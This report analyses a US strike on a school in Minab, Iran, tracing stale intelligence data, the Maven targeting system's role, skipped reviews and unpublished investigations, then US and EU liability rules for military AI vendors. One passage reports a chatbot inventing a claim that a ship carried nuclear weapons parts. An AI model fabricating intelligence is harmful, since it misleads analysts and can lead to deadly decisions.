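The agency that owns the data in this case is the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Its target database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. An automated replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the target database. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. The DIA may not have known about the school in Minab, but it had good reason to expect that some of its entries were badly out of date.

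The planners reportedly used seven-year-old images. Those would date from about 2019, after the walls had gone up and the playground markings had appeared, so their age alone does not explain the mistake. Either the images were older than reported, or they did not show enough detail, or nobody examined them for signs of a school. The Pentagon could settle this by publishing the dates of the images.

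### Reviews that could have caught the error

Before a strike, US commanders can ask for target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. US Central Command, which ran the war, reviewed its targets beforehand, but it remains unclear whether anyone asked for vetting.

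Analysts can also compare new satellite images with old ones to look for changes. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that it is unclear whether anyone requested a comparison either. Without one, reviewers who had only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt it.

The Pentagon's specialists in preventing civilian harm might have checked other sources, but none of them reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched. Their teams across the Pentagon had shrunk by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's own team had gone from ten people to one.

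Bloomberg's sources also blame the pace, because US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Checking 1,000 sites for half an hour each, for example, would take 500 hours of work, or one eight-hour shift for about 63 analysts. If software first compared every site with a public map and flagged 5 percent as doubtful, analysts could check those 50 in 25 hours of work. The pace is also a weak excuse for a target on the first day's list, since staff could have checked it before the war began.

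The most serious allegation about the reviews is that senior commanders ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence on potential targets in Iran for the sake of "expediency", and that this led directly to the strike. Officials told CNN this, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. If they are right, the commanders had been warned that intelligence was out of date, but the public accounts do not make clear whether any of the warnings named the Minab site.

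### The dispute over Maven's role

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials who said that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. Torpey gives a more specific account, in which staff entered the Minab site into Maven with other candidates and the system recommended it as a target for the first day.

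The role of Maven's language model is less clear. The Decoder cites reports that Anthropic's Claude, then part of Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot apparently did not play a decisive role. Semafor's sources blame people, not AI.

Most of these accounts could be true at once. Maven may have ranked the site highly because the database called it a naval facility, in which case the system passed on a human error and made it more prominent. But nobody outside the investigation has seen records of what was on the screen, how Maven ranked the site, or whether a person had already chosen it. Until someone publishes those records, there is not enough public evidence to say that AI "caused" the strike or that it had nothing to do with it.

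### The death toll

The strike took place at about 10:45 a.m. local time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which in March reported a death toll of at least 175. Later reports gave lower figures, with Klare citing more than 170 deaths in May and Associated Press' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) citing more than 165 in June.

The most detailed count of the dead is 156. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) attributes it to the Minab prosecutor, who listed 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. The prosecutor counted 73 boys among the dead pupils, although some outlets call the school all-girls. Torpey puts the number of children killed at 123 or more.

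The UN figures are consistent with the count of 156 deaths in Minab. According to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), the mission counted at least 178 civilians killed in Minab and in a second strike on the town of Lamerd. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, puts the deaths in Lamerd at 22, which leaves 156 for Minab. This agreement only modestly supports the count, because the figures for Minab rely on Iranian officials.

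### The investigations and the unpublished report

Officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States had hit the school. President Trump nevertheless said in March that Iran had done it. On March 11, The New York Times reported the military's preliminary finding that the United States was responsible and had used outdated targeting data. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued the next day that relying on such data showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. By June, Trump was saying that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose.

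The military normally assesses a strike in three stages. It completed the first two within a week, and both supported reports that the strike was American. In the third stage, DIA analysts usually study all the available intelligence, but by early July nobody had ordered them to start. One CNN source said this was because the DIA could not work alongside the independent investigation that began in March. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claims about an earlier attack on Iran. The agency's director lost his job after that assessment.

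A general from outside Central Command led the independent investigation and submitted findings to the command in April. An official told CNN that the delay since then came from having to examine mistakes that went back years. Meanwhile, Central Command let only a few officers see what investigators had learned from interviews. The restriction could have led to deaths, because commanders still ordering strikes on Iran were using target data that might contain similar errors.

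More than 120 House Democrats asked in March what role Maven had played in the strike, and the Pentagon has not replied publicly. Senators tried in June to block Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon handed over the investigation, and lawmakers demanded the findings again in July, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). In October, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026) described a plan to withhold the report until after the November 3 midterm elections. The Pentagon had still not released it as of November 26, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Officials say the report blames bad intelligence, outdated satellite images and too much reliance on Maven.

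### What the UN mission found

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported on September 17 that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission considered the school clearly identifiable, found no evidence of military use, and said the failure to verify the target went "beyond mere negligence". AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) quotes the mission's conclusion that the United States was "aware of a substantial risk" of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly.

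Anzalone writes that the mission found the school building was "intentionally targeted", which means that the missiles were not aimed at the neighbouring base. The mission based its finding on recklessness, so the finding does not imply that the planners knew the building was a school.

"Reasonable grounds" is the usual standard for a UN inquiry and is much lower than the proof a criminal court needs. The finding concerns the state, so it does not establish any officer's guilt. As with other war crimes, a prosecutor would also have to persuade a court that recklessness is enough to convict. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible, according to Crust News, and the Pentagon declined to comment.

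The mission also reported that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, which the leaks about the database do not explain. If so, there may have been two data errors. A report that someone is inside a building can go out of date within an hour, whereas a database entry about the building does so over years, and different people would have been responsible for checking each. A correct entry might still have prevented the strike by showing planners that the commander's reported location was a school.

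### Who blames whom

Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it is not clear why they expected this. This is an unusual form of automation bias, because the staff apparently trusted the software to run a check that it may never have included.

According to Torpey, a Palantir spokesperson denied that the firm was responsible for the data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and said nothing pointed to a fault in its software. Two people familiar with its contracts said the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data. Palantir's denial is convincing about the data, since it did not maintain the DIA's records, but less so about the deficiencies, because after the strike it added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. These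 features have reportedly already caught some anomalies. By November, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026), the company was emphasising civilian protection.

The new features show that such a check was possible, but they don't show that Palantir had promised one. Treating every improvement as an admission of guilt would also be unwise, because it would give companies a reason to leave dangerous software unfixed. But an integrator knows better than its users what its platform does not check. Some of Palantir's employees, including former senior officers, have high-level clearances at Central Command's headquarters, so the company was well placed to learn what staff expected of the software. Training materials and support messages would show whether it ever corrected mistaken expectations.

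Former officials put more of the blame on the armed forces. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. His criticism applies both to the commanders in 2026 and to those who let the profession decline before them.

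Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told Newsweek that such harm often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up such errors. In his experience, armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them". A buyer that never asked for a warning about old records shares the blame for its absence, which bears on part of Palantir's defence.

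Each account favors the people who give it, since officers look better if the software misled them and Palantir looks better if the data was at fault. The table therefore lists each failure separately, with the strength of the public evidence for it.

| Failure | Who mainly answers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The target database still listed the school as military | DIA, as data owner | Strong that the listing was wrong, because public images contradict it |
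| The analyst's note did not reach the target database | The institution, for leaving the systems unconnected | Unnamed officials |
| Maven did not warn about the old record | Palantir, as integrator, if it led users to expect a warning; otherwise the armed force, for not requiring one | Disputed |
| Staff relied on Maven to find old records | The armed force, for its training; operators too, if they had clear instructions | Unnamed officials |
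| Nobody confirmed the building's current use | Commanders, and the operators who prepared the target | UN finding, with the details unpublished |
| Commanders ignored warnings about old data | Commanders | Unnamed officials |
| Few specialists in civilian harm remained | The institution's leaders | Unnamed officials |

The table omits the developers of Maven's models because no public evidence points to a fault in the models' training. The analyst who wrote the 2019 note did the job properly, but an investigator would want to know whether anyone had told the analyst that the tool did not feed the target database.

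### Why this was stale data and not model collapse

The wrong entry was live data. An investigator can tell a live data error from a training fault by asking what would happen if only the data or only the models changed. The site would still have appeared as a naval facility if engineers had replaced every model in Maven but not corrected the database. If a clerk had corrected the entry, the same models would have received "school" and would probably not have recommended a strike.

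People made the original entry when it was true, or recently had been, but failed to update it. No public evidence suggests that Maven's models had trained on earlier models' output, which model collapse would require.

Training might still have been a secondary cause. If a vision model examined a recent image of the site and missed the playground, its training could be the reason, but no public account establishes that this happened.

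Torpey mentions another case, in which the model did create the error. A special operations analyst used a chatbot that invented a claim that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Updating a database would not have prevented that, and investigators would need the chatbot's version and the analyst's exact question to find out how it happened. A headline about "bad AI intelligence" could describe both cases, but different people could have prevented each one.

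### What the Somalia figures can show

One strike cannot show whether AI makes such errors more or less common. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for the monitoring group Airwars, looks for a pattern in Somalia, where Maven's models arrived in December 2017. The number of US strikes rose from 64 in the period before their arrival to 153 in the period after, and the minimum number of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79.

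Most of the rise in deaths corresponds to the rise in strikes. Deaths per strike rose by roughly a third, from about 0.39 to 0.52. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 19 fewer than the actual number. One or two especially deadly strikes could account for that difference.

Even a larger difference would not isolate the effect of AI. The first Trump administration relaxed the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, months before Maven arrived, which could have increased the number of strikes and the risk that commanders accepted. The targets and the fighting also changed. Most importantly, the number of strikes that Maven assisted is secret, so nobody outside the government can compare strikes with and without it in the same months. Maven could have prevented some deaths while other changes made the campaign more dangerous, or it could have contributed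 to more deaths.

The study's more cautious claim, that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm, is therefore sound. It is still useful because supporters of these systems often promise greater precision. Lewis makes the same point from the military's side, saying that an armed force that does not assess the effects of its AI cannot know whether its tools make things better or worse.

### Records that would allow tracing

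The simplest useful record would show whether AI played any part in a strike. Shabibi describes a 2019 attack in Barisha, Syria, in which Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed and a commander called in helicopters. The helicopters killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who told NPR that he and his friends had been on their way home from work. The military rejected his claim. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, so for seven years Barakat could not have known to ask about the software. After a strike on February 2, 2024, that killed another young man, Airwars and The Independent had to ask Central Command whether AI was the source of the error.

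To trace an error like the one in Minab, investigators would need these records:

1. The target entry as it stood on the day, with every earlier version, the date of its last review and the source of each fact.
2. Notes about the same location in other systems, with a list of who could see them.
3. The images that reviewers opened, and the dates on which satellites took them.
4. A copy of what the system displayed, including the ranking, the inputs and the versions of the software and models.
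5. Any request for vetting or an image comparison, and the answer.
6. Every warning about the data, with the name of the person who overruled it and the reason.
7. The names of those who approved the target, the time they had and the files they opened.
8. The contract, manuals and training materials that describe what the system checks.

The first three records would show where the data error began, and the next four would show who could have stopped it. The manuals would show whether staff had any reason to expect Maven to find old entries.

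Keeping records is of limited use if the organisation under investigation controls them. An Associated Press (2026) reconstruction noted in July that the public still had no final account of the bombing, although the military had evidence almost immediately. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) criticises the Pentagon for having no rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. An inspector from outside the command could at least seal a copy of the records on the first day, before anyone decides what to release.

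### Why other fields are harder to trace

Journalists could reconstruct much of the Minab case because the school was a fixed site that commercial companies had photographed for years. Witnesses also filmed the attack, and missiles leave debris. Outsiders have no comparable evidence for a base's network traffic or a radar pulse.

| Field | Records that probably survive | Records that are harder to obtain |
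|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence | The alert, its score and the analyst's response | The traffic and equipment list at that moment, and any logs that an intruder deleted |
| Electronic warfare | The label on the crew's screen and the version of the signal library | The raw signal, and proof of which transmitter sent it |
| Information operations | The chart or summary that staff received | Deleted posts, the exact model behind an online service, and what residents believed |

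In cyber defence, the main problem is that the evidence keeps changing. Technicians who repair a server after an incident may overwrite the data the tool analysed, and an equipment list usually shows only its latest version. An armed force could preserve some of this evidence with little storage, since one-kilobyte summaries of a million events a day would take up only about a gigabyte. Full recordings of the network traffic would be far larger, so it might keep those only for the hours around a serious alert.

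An aircraft's receiver may reduce a radar pulse to a few measurements, such as its frequency and length, and discard the rest. Investigators could then check whether the measurements matched an entry in the library, but not whether a model's output had depended on a quirk of the receiver. Even with the full signal, they might need secret intelligence to identify the radar that sent it, and an enemy will not let anyone inspect the transmitter.

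Data errors are hardest to trace in information operations. Platforms delete posts and withdraw access, and a company that supplies a language model over the internet can replace it without the user noticing. An armed force can save the posts, the wording of each request and the answers as they arrive, although storing residents' posts for years raises privacy problems. Those files would show how the tool produced its estimate of local opinion but not whether the estimate was right, because a town's beliefs cannot be checked against an image from 2018.

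## Whether law and contracts can reach vendors

An injured person who can trace a bad recommendation to a vendor's data may still be unable to get compensation from the vendor. US law gives military suppliers defences that ordinary companies lack, and the government can keep secret evidence out of court. Many of a vendor's duties therefore come from its contract, which usually only the armed force can enforce.

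### The government contractor defence

Since a 1950 Supreme Court ruling, US service members have generally been unable to sue the government over injuries connected with their service. The manufacturer is often the only party they or their families can sue.

*Boyle v. United Technologies* was a case of this kind. A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash in a training exercise, and his father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward. The government's contract required it to open outward. In 1988 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that state law cannot make a supplier pay for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions hold:

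1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the United States about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

People cannot sue the government for using its discretion to choose a design, and the court in *Boyle* did not want them to challenge the same choice by suing the manufacturer. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (1993) quotes *Boyle*'s reasons for the conditions a manufacturer must meet to use this defense. The first two ensure that a government officer, and not only the contractor, considered the design feature. Without the third, a supplier could hide a risk to keep its contract and then escape liability for it.

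Many products fall outside the defence. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) repeats that the defence generally does not protect a supplier who sold a stock model, or whose specifications did not mention the feature that failed. *Boyle* gave the example of an air conditioner. If the government specifies only the cooling capacity, the manufacturer can meet both the contract and a state's safety rules, so state law still applies. Judge Jerry Smith of the Fifth Circuit applied the same limit to a contractor whose work in New Orleans had allegedly contributed to flooding after Hurricane Katrina, and the contractor lost its immunity because its specifications were not precise enough. A company that sells the armed forces a general-purpose language model with few changes would probably have the same problem.

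### A model that the vendor retrains

A vendor may replace an AI model several times a year, whereas the helicopter hatch in *Boyle* stayed as the manufacturer built it. Suppose the Army tests and approves the network-defence tool in January. The vendor retrains it in June, and in July the new version misses an intrusion that the old one would have caught. The intruder tampers with a fuel pump, injuring a soldier. Courts have rarely had occasion to apply *Boyle* to such a case, so what follows is a prediction.

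To meet the first condition, the vendor would have to show that officials approved the feature that failed. A requirement to "detect 95 percent of intrusions" sets a result but leaves the choice of training data to the vendor, much as specifying the air conditioner's cooling capacity leaves its design to the manufacturer. The vendor's position is stronger if officials reviewed the June data and the rules for labelling it. Signing off on a version number is unlikely to be enough, because courts look for real review.

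The second condition requires the July version to conform. The January test results are weak evidence of that, because the July version was retrained in June. If the vendor's staff mislabelled a batch of examples in breach of an approved procedure, the fault resembles a manufacturing error, which the defence does not normally cover.

The third condition requires the vendor to disclose only the dangers it knew about. If its tests in June showed that detection of one type of attack had fallen from 90 to 72 percent, it had to tell the Army. But a vendor that never ran the test had nothing to report. An armed force can close this loophole by requiring the test in the specifications.

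The defence becomes stronger as the government takes more control. If the Army supplies the data, sets the alert threshold and approves each update after a proper review, the vendor can fairly say that it followed instructions. This is a reasonable way to divide blame, but it can leave an injured soldier unable to sue either the vendor or the Army.

### Combat operations after *Hencely*

A second defence comes from the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the US government for some wrongs but excludes claims "arising out of the combatant activities" of its forces in wartime. The exclusion mentions only the government, but in 2009 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, extended its protection to contractors. The case was brought by Iraqis who said contractors had abused them at Abu Ghraib prison. The court held that they could not bring such claims against a contractor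 integrated into combat activities under military command. The Fourth Circuit later adopted the rule and applied it even to contractors who had allegedly disobeyed the military.

The Supreme Court rejected that version in April 2026 by six votes to three. Winston Hencely, an Army specialist, suffered permanent brain injuries in 2016 when he confronted a suicide bomber at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The bomber worked on the base for a subcontractor of Fluor, and Fluor was supposed to escort him whenever he left his work site. An Army investigation found that Fluor had left him unsupervised and let him borrow tools that he used to build the bomb. The court held that Hencely could sue because the military had neither ordered nor authorised Fluor's conduct. On its reasoning, the defence could apply only when a claim in effect challenges the military's own conduct or decision.

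A claim over an AI tool would depend largely on who made the choice that caused the error. If the Army set a high alert threshold to reduce false alarms, a claim about that threshold challenges a military decision. If the vendor broke a contractual duty to check its training data, the claim looks more like Hencely's.

Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, predicted that Fluor would demand sensitive documents, cross-examine commanders and blame the military for letting a former Taliban member work on the base. An AI vendor would have good reason to do the same and to point to the data owner's records. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicted that defence contractors would reconsider their risks and prices, so the government may end up paying part of the cost of any liability through higher prices.

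Hencely has won only the right to continue his case. He also has an unusual advantage, since the Army blamed the contractor in a report he could read. Families of the victims in Minab have no such report.

### State secrets

The US government can ask a court to exclude evidence if disclosing it would endanger national security, even when both parties to the lawsuit are private. The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in 1953, after the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash asked for the accident report. The Air Force said the report would reveal secret equipment, and the Court accepted this claim without reading the report. The report, made public decades later, described maintenance failures and contained little about the equipment.

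Secrecy can end a lawsuit against a vendor. In 1987 two Iraqi missiles struck the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. Relatives sued the makers of the ship's Phalanx missile-defence system, claiming it was defective. Two federal appeals courts upheld the dismissal of such claims in the early 1990s because a trial would have required secret information about how the system worked. Relatives of a crew misled by a radar-warning tool would need to prove what the tool should have recognised, but the signal library that would show this is secret.

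Contract claims can fail in the same way. After the Navy cancelled a stealth aircraft in 1991, its builders argued that the government had withheld knowledge they needed, and the government invoked state secrets. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court held that if secrecy prevents a court from judging such a defence, neither side can collect from the other. A vendor that blames an agency for withholding recordings could therefore be unable to prove its claim, but the armed force might also be unable to recover its money.

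The barrier is lower when the fault is in unclassified material. A claimant could test the commercial version of a malware detector on public samples, or compare a sales brochure with the vendor's own test results.

### The European position

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems that companies supply, or authorities use, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exemption depends on the system's purpose, regardless of who supplies it. If a police force later uses a military image-recognition tool for ordinary policing, the Act can apply to that use. Selling a system to an army does not exempt it from the Act if its maker also sells it for civilian purposes.

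The EU's new Product Liability Directive has no equivalent exclusion for military products. It covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly treats software as a product. As in many other product claims, an injured person does not have to prove carelessness. The directive also addresses the retraining problem more directly than *Boyle* does. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that arises after delivery if the cause is an update under its control or the lack of an update needed for safety.

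Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain losses, chiefly death, injury and damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work. A civilian injured by a defective system could in principle claim compensation, but an army could not recover the cost of a wrongly disconnected server. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses, but the directive does not make clear how this would work when a defence ministry insists on secrecy.

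### What a contract can settle in advance

Standard US contract terms impose few obligations on vendors. The usual clause for commercial products in the Federal Acquisition Regulation has long required the seller to guarantee that an item is fit for the purpose described in the contract. Unless an express warranty provides otherwise, the seller is not liable for "consequential damages" from defects in items the government has accepted. If the network-defence tool wrongly disconnects a server, the vendor may have to repair the model, but it probably won't have to pay for the late fuel deliveries unless the contract requires it.

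Official guidance suggests what to add to contracts. The Defense Innovation Unit, which helps the Pentagon buy commercial technology, published guidelines in 2021 that tell project teams to establish where their data came from, who may change the system, how to audit it and how to return to an earlier version. In 2025 a group supported by the European Commission issued updated model clauses for public bodies that buy AI, covering data quality, logs, accuracy and audits. The clauses are voluntary and were not written for armed forces, but a defence ministry could borrow from them. The White House's 2025 rules on buying AI also call for continued testing and monitoring, but they exempt national security systems, which would include most of the tools discussed here.

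The table suggests terms for the electronic warfare tool. The numbers are illustrations.

| Matter | A term that both sides could check |
|---|---|
| Supplying and refreshing data | The armed force sends labelled recordings within five days of capture, and the vendor delivers an update within 72 hours of receiving them |
| Synthetic data | For each version, the vendor states the share of generated data, which model or simulator produced it and how someone checked the labels |
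| Accuracy | The tool recognises at least 90 percent of signals from each important type of radar, in a test on recordings newer than its training data |
| Drift | A named team monitors incoming signals and reports significant changes within two days |
| Logs | The armed force keeps inputs, outputs and version numbers, while the vendor keeps the training history for the same period |
| Inspection | A cleared inspector who reports to neither side's project team may copy both sets of records |

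The accuracy term sets a minimum for each type of radar because an average can hide complete failure on one type. Suppose the tool must recognise 20 types and the test uses the same number of signals from each. A version that always recognises 19 types and never the last scores 95 percent. If the missed type is a rare missile radar, the vendor would meet a required average of 95 percent while failing at the task that matters most.

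A duty to monitor drift is unfair to a vendor that cannot see the data. Anthropic, for example, could not see the Pentagon's prompts to its Claude models, so it could not have noticed if a new kind of document was causing errors. An armed force that refuses such access has to monitor drift itself, or at least send the vendor examples of errors.

Even a good contract depends on the buyer's willingness to enforce it, and an armed force may avoid a quarrel with a supplier it cannot quickly replace. The False Claims Act reduces this problem when a vendor is dishonest. It allows an insider to sue on the government's behalf when a contractor knowingly makes false claims for payment, and the contractor can owe three times the government's loss. An engineer who knew that the vendor had invented its test results could sue under the Act. The Act would not help against a vendor that was careless but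 honest.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested how much say a vendor can keep over the use of its model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise, he would label it a supply-chain risk or use emergency powers to compel it to supply the model without restrictions.

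Anthropic refused, saying that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions, and offered to help it switch suppliers.

The Pentagon objected to a company setting limits beyond those in the law. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had suggested that officials call it in real time to request an exception. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), he also said that an executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding and told the Pentagon that it had no objection to that use.

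Hegseth issued the label under two laws, and the courts have disagreed about the resulting designations. On August 27 the California court set aside the designation under the older law, which concerns sabotage and subversion by an "adversary". The court found that the Pentagon had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

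The D.C. Circuit voted two to one on September 25 to uphold the designation under a broader 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority did not think the designation required a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor that openly enforces limits on its product. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

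On October 13, Anthropic asked the court to reconsider its September ruling, according to Reuters' *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding* (2026). On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. The ruling stands in the meantime.

The case shows that a vendor has little control over a model once the military has it. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, change a deployed version or shut it down. It could enforce its restrictions only through the contract. Its main influence came from training the next version, and this worried the D.C. Circuit. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Katsas said at the hearing in May that AI three months later would be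 "totally different from the AI of today". The same influence could weaken a vendor's defense in a liability case, because a company that trains each version can hardly claim that the government designed it.

Neither court had to decide who pays when bad data leads to a bad recommendation. Michael's memorandum mentioned "drift", the possibility that Claude could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. The California court found it undisputed that a deployed Claude model is static and cannot degrade on its own. That finding addresses the concern about secret changes, but not distribution shift, in which an unchanged model performs worse because its inputs differ from its training data. The court also noted that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test every new version before use, without Anthropic's supervision. In a lawsuit over a faulty recommendation, the vendor would probably cite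 those tests as evidence that the government had accepted the risk.

An "any lawful use" clause could help a vendor. If the company warns that its model is unreliable for a task and the military insists on the right to use it anyway, the military would find it harder to blame the company for that choice. The company could still be blamed for mislabelled training data that it never mentioned.

### Bills in Congress

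Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI models. None was law on December 4. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would go furthest on liability by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

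All three would put a regulator in the Commerce Department and set general rules for AI developers, not for military purchasing. A developer that supplies the Pentagon would presumably still have to follow them for its public models. It is unclear whether the SAFE AI Act's liability would cover a version adapted for classified work. A court might also decide that a false alert is not the model's "action" if an officer gave the order.

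The AI LEAD Act, a bill from September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court for defective design or inadequate warnings. *Boyle* and *Hencely* concern when federal interests override state law, so a right to sue created by Congress might avoid that conflict. Contractors would ask Congress or the courts for a defence like the one in *Boyle*.

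The bills that clearly cover military use do not place their main duties on vendors. The House bill on autonomous weapons requires commanders or operators to verify targets, and the Senate's draft defence bill requires systems to keep records. The Pentagon would probably pass the record-keeping duty on to vendors through contracts, but neither bill is aimed at compensating people for bad data. Any bill not passed by the time this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

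### A late radar update

Suppose an enemy changes the pulse interval of a missile radar on day 0. An aircraft records the new signal on day 3, and on day 5 the armed force sends a labelled recording to the vendor. The contract allows 72 hours, so the update is due on day 8, but the vendor delivers it on day 12. On day 10 the vendor's tool labels the radar as a merchant ship's. The crew does not turn away, and a missile damages the aircraft and injures the pilot.

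The vendor plainly broke the contract, but the delay may not have caused the injury. If the armed force needs three days to test and load an update, one delivered on time would have reached the aircraft on day 11, a day too late. If it needs one day, the update would have been on board on day 9, and the vendor's delay did contribute to the injury. The pilot's lawyers would therefore need to know how long the armed force usually takes to test and load updates, as well as the vendor's delivery date.

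Small changes to the story move most of the responsibility to someone else.

| What happened | Who mainly answers | Likely consequence in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor had the recording and missed its deadline, and a punctual update would have arrived in time | Vendor | The armed force can claim under the contract, and the pilot has a fair case because the vendor broke its instructions |
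| The vendor delivered on time, but the unit did not load the update | The unit and its commander | Discipline or an internal inquiry, since the pilot generally cannot sue the government |
| An intelligence agency withheld the recording to protect its source | The agency | Probably no lawsuit, and the vendor may be unable to prove why it never received the recording |
| The vendor saw the new signal in another customer's data but had no duty to update | The vendor for its silence, and the armed force for a weak contract | The vendor may lose the contractor defence because it did not warn of a known danger |
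| The commander knew the tool was out of date and did not tell the crew | Commander | Professional consequences, and possibly a court-martial for neglect |
| Nobody had recorded the new signal | Probably nobody | Support for the pilot through military benefits |

The fourth case is the hardest, because the other customer may have forbidden the vendor to share its data. The vendor could still have warned that the tool might confuse the two radars, without saying where it learned this.

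Proving any of these versions depends mostly on dates. An armed force could keep an unclassified log that identifies each file only by a number and records when each party sent, received and loaded it. A court could then establish who was late without learning anything about the radar.
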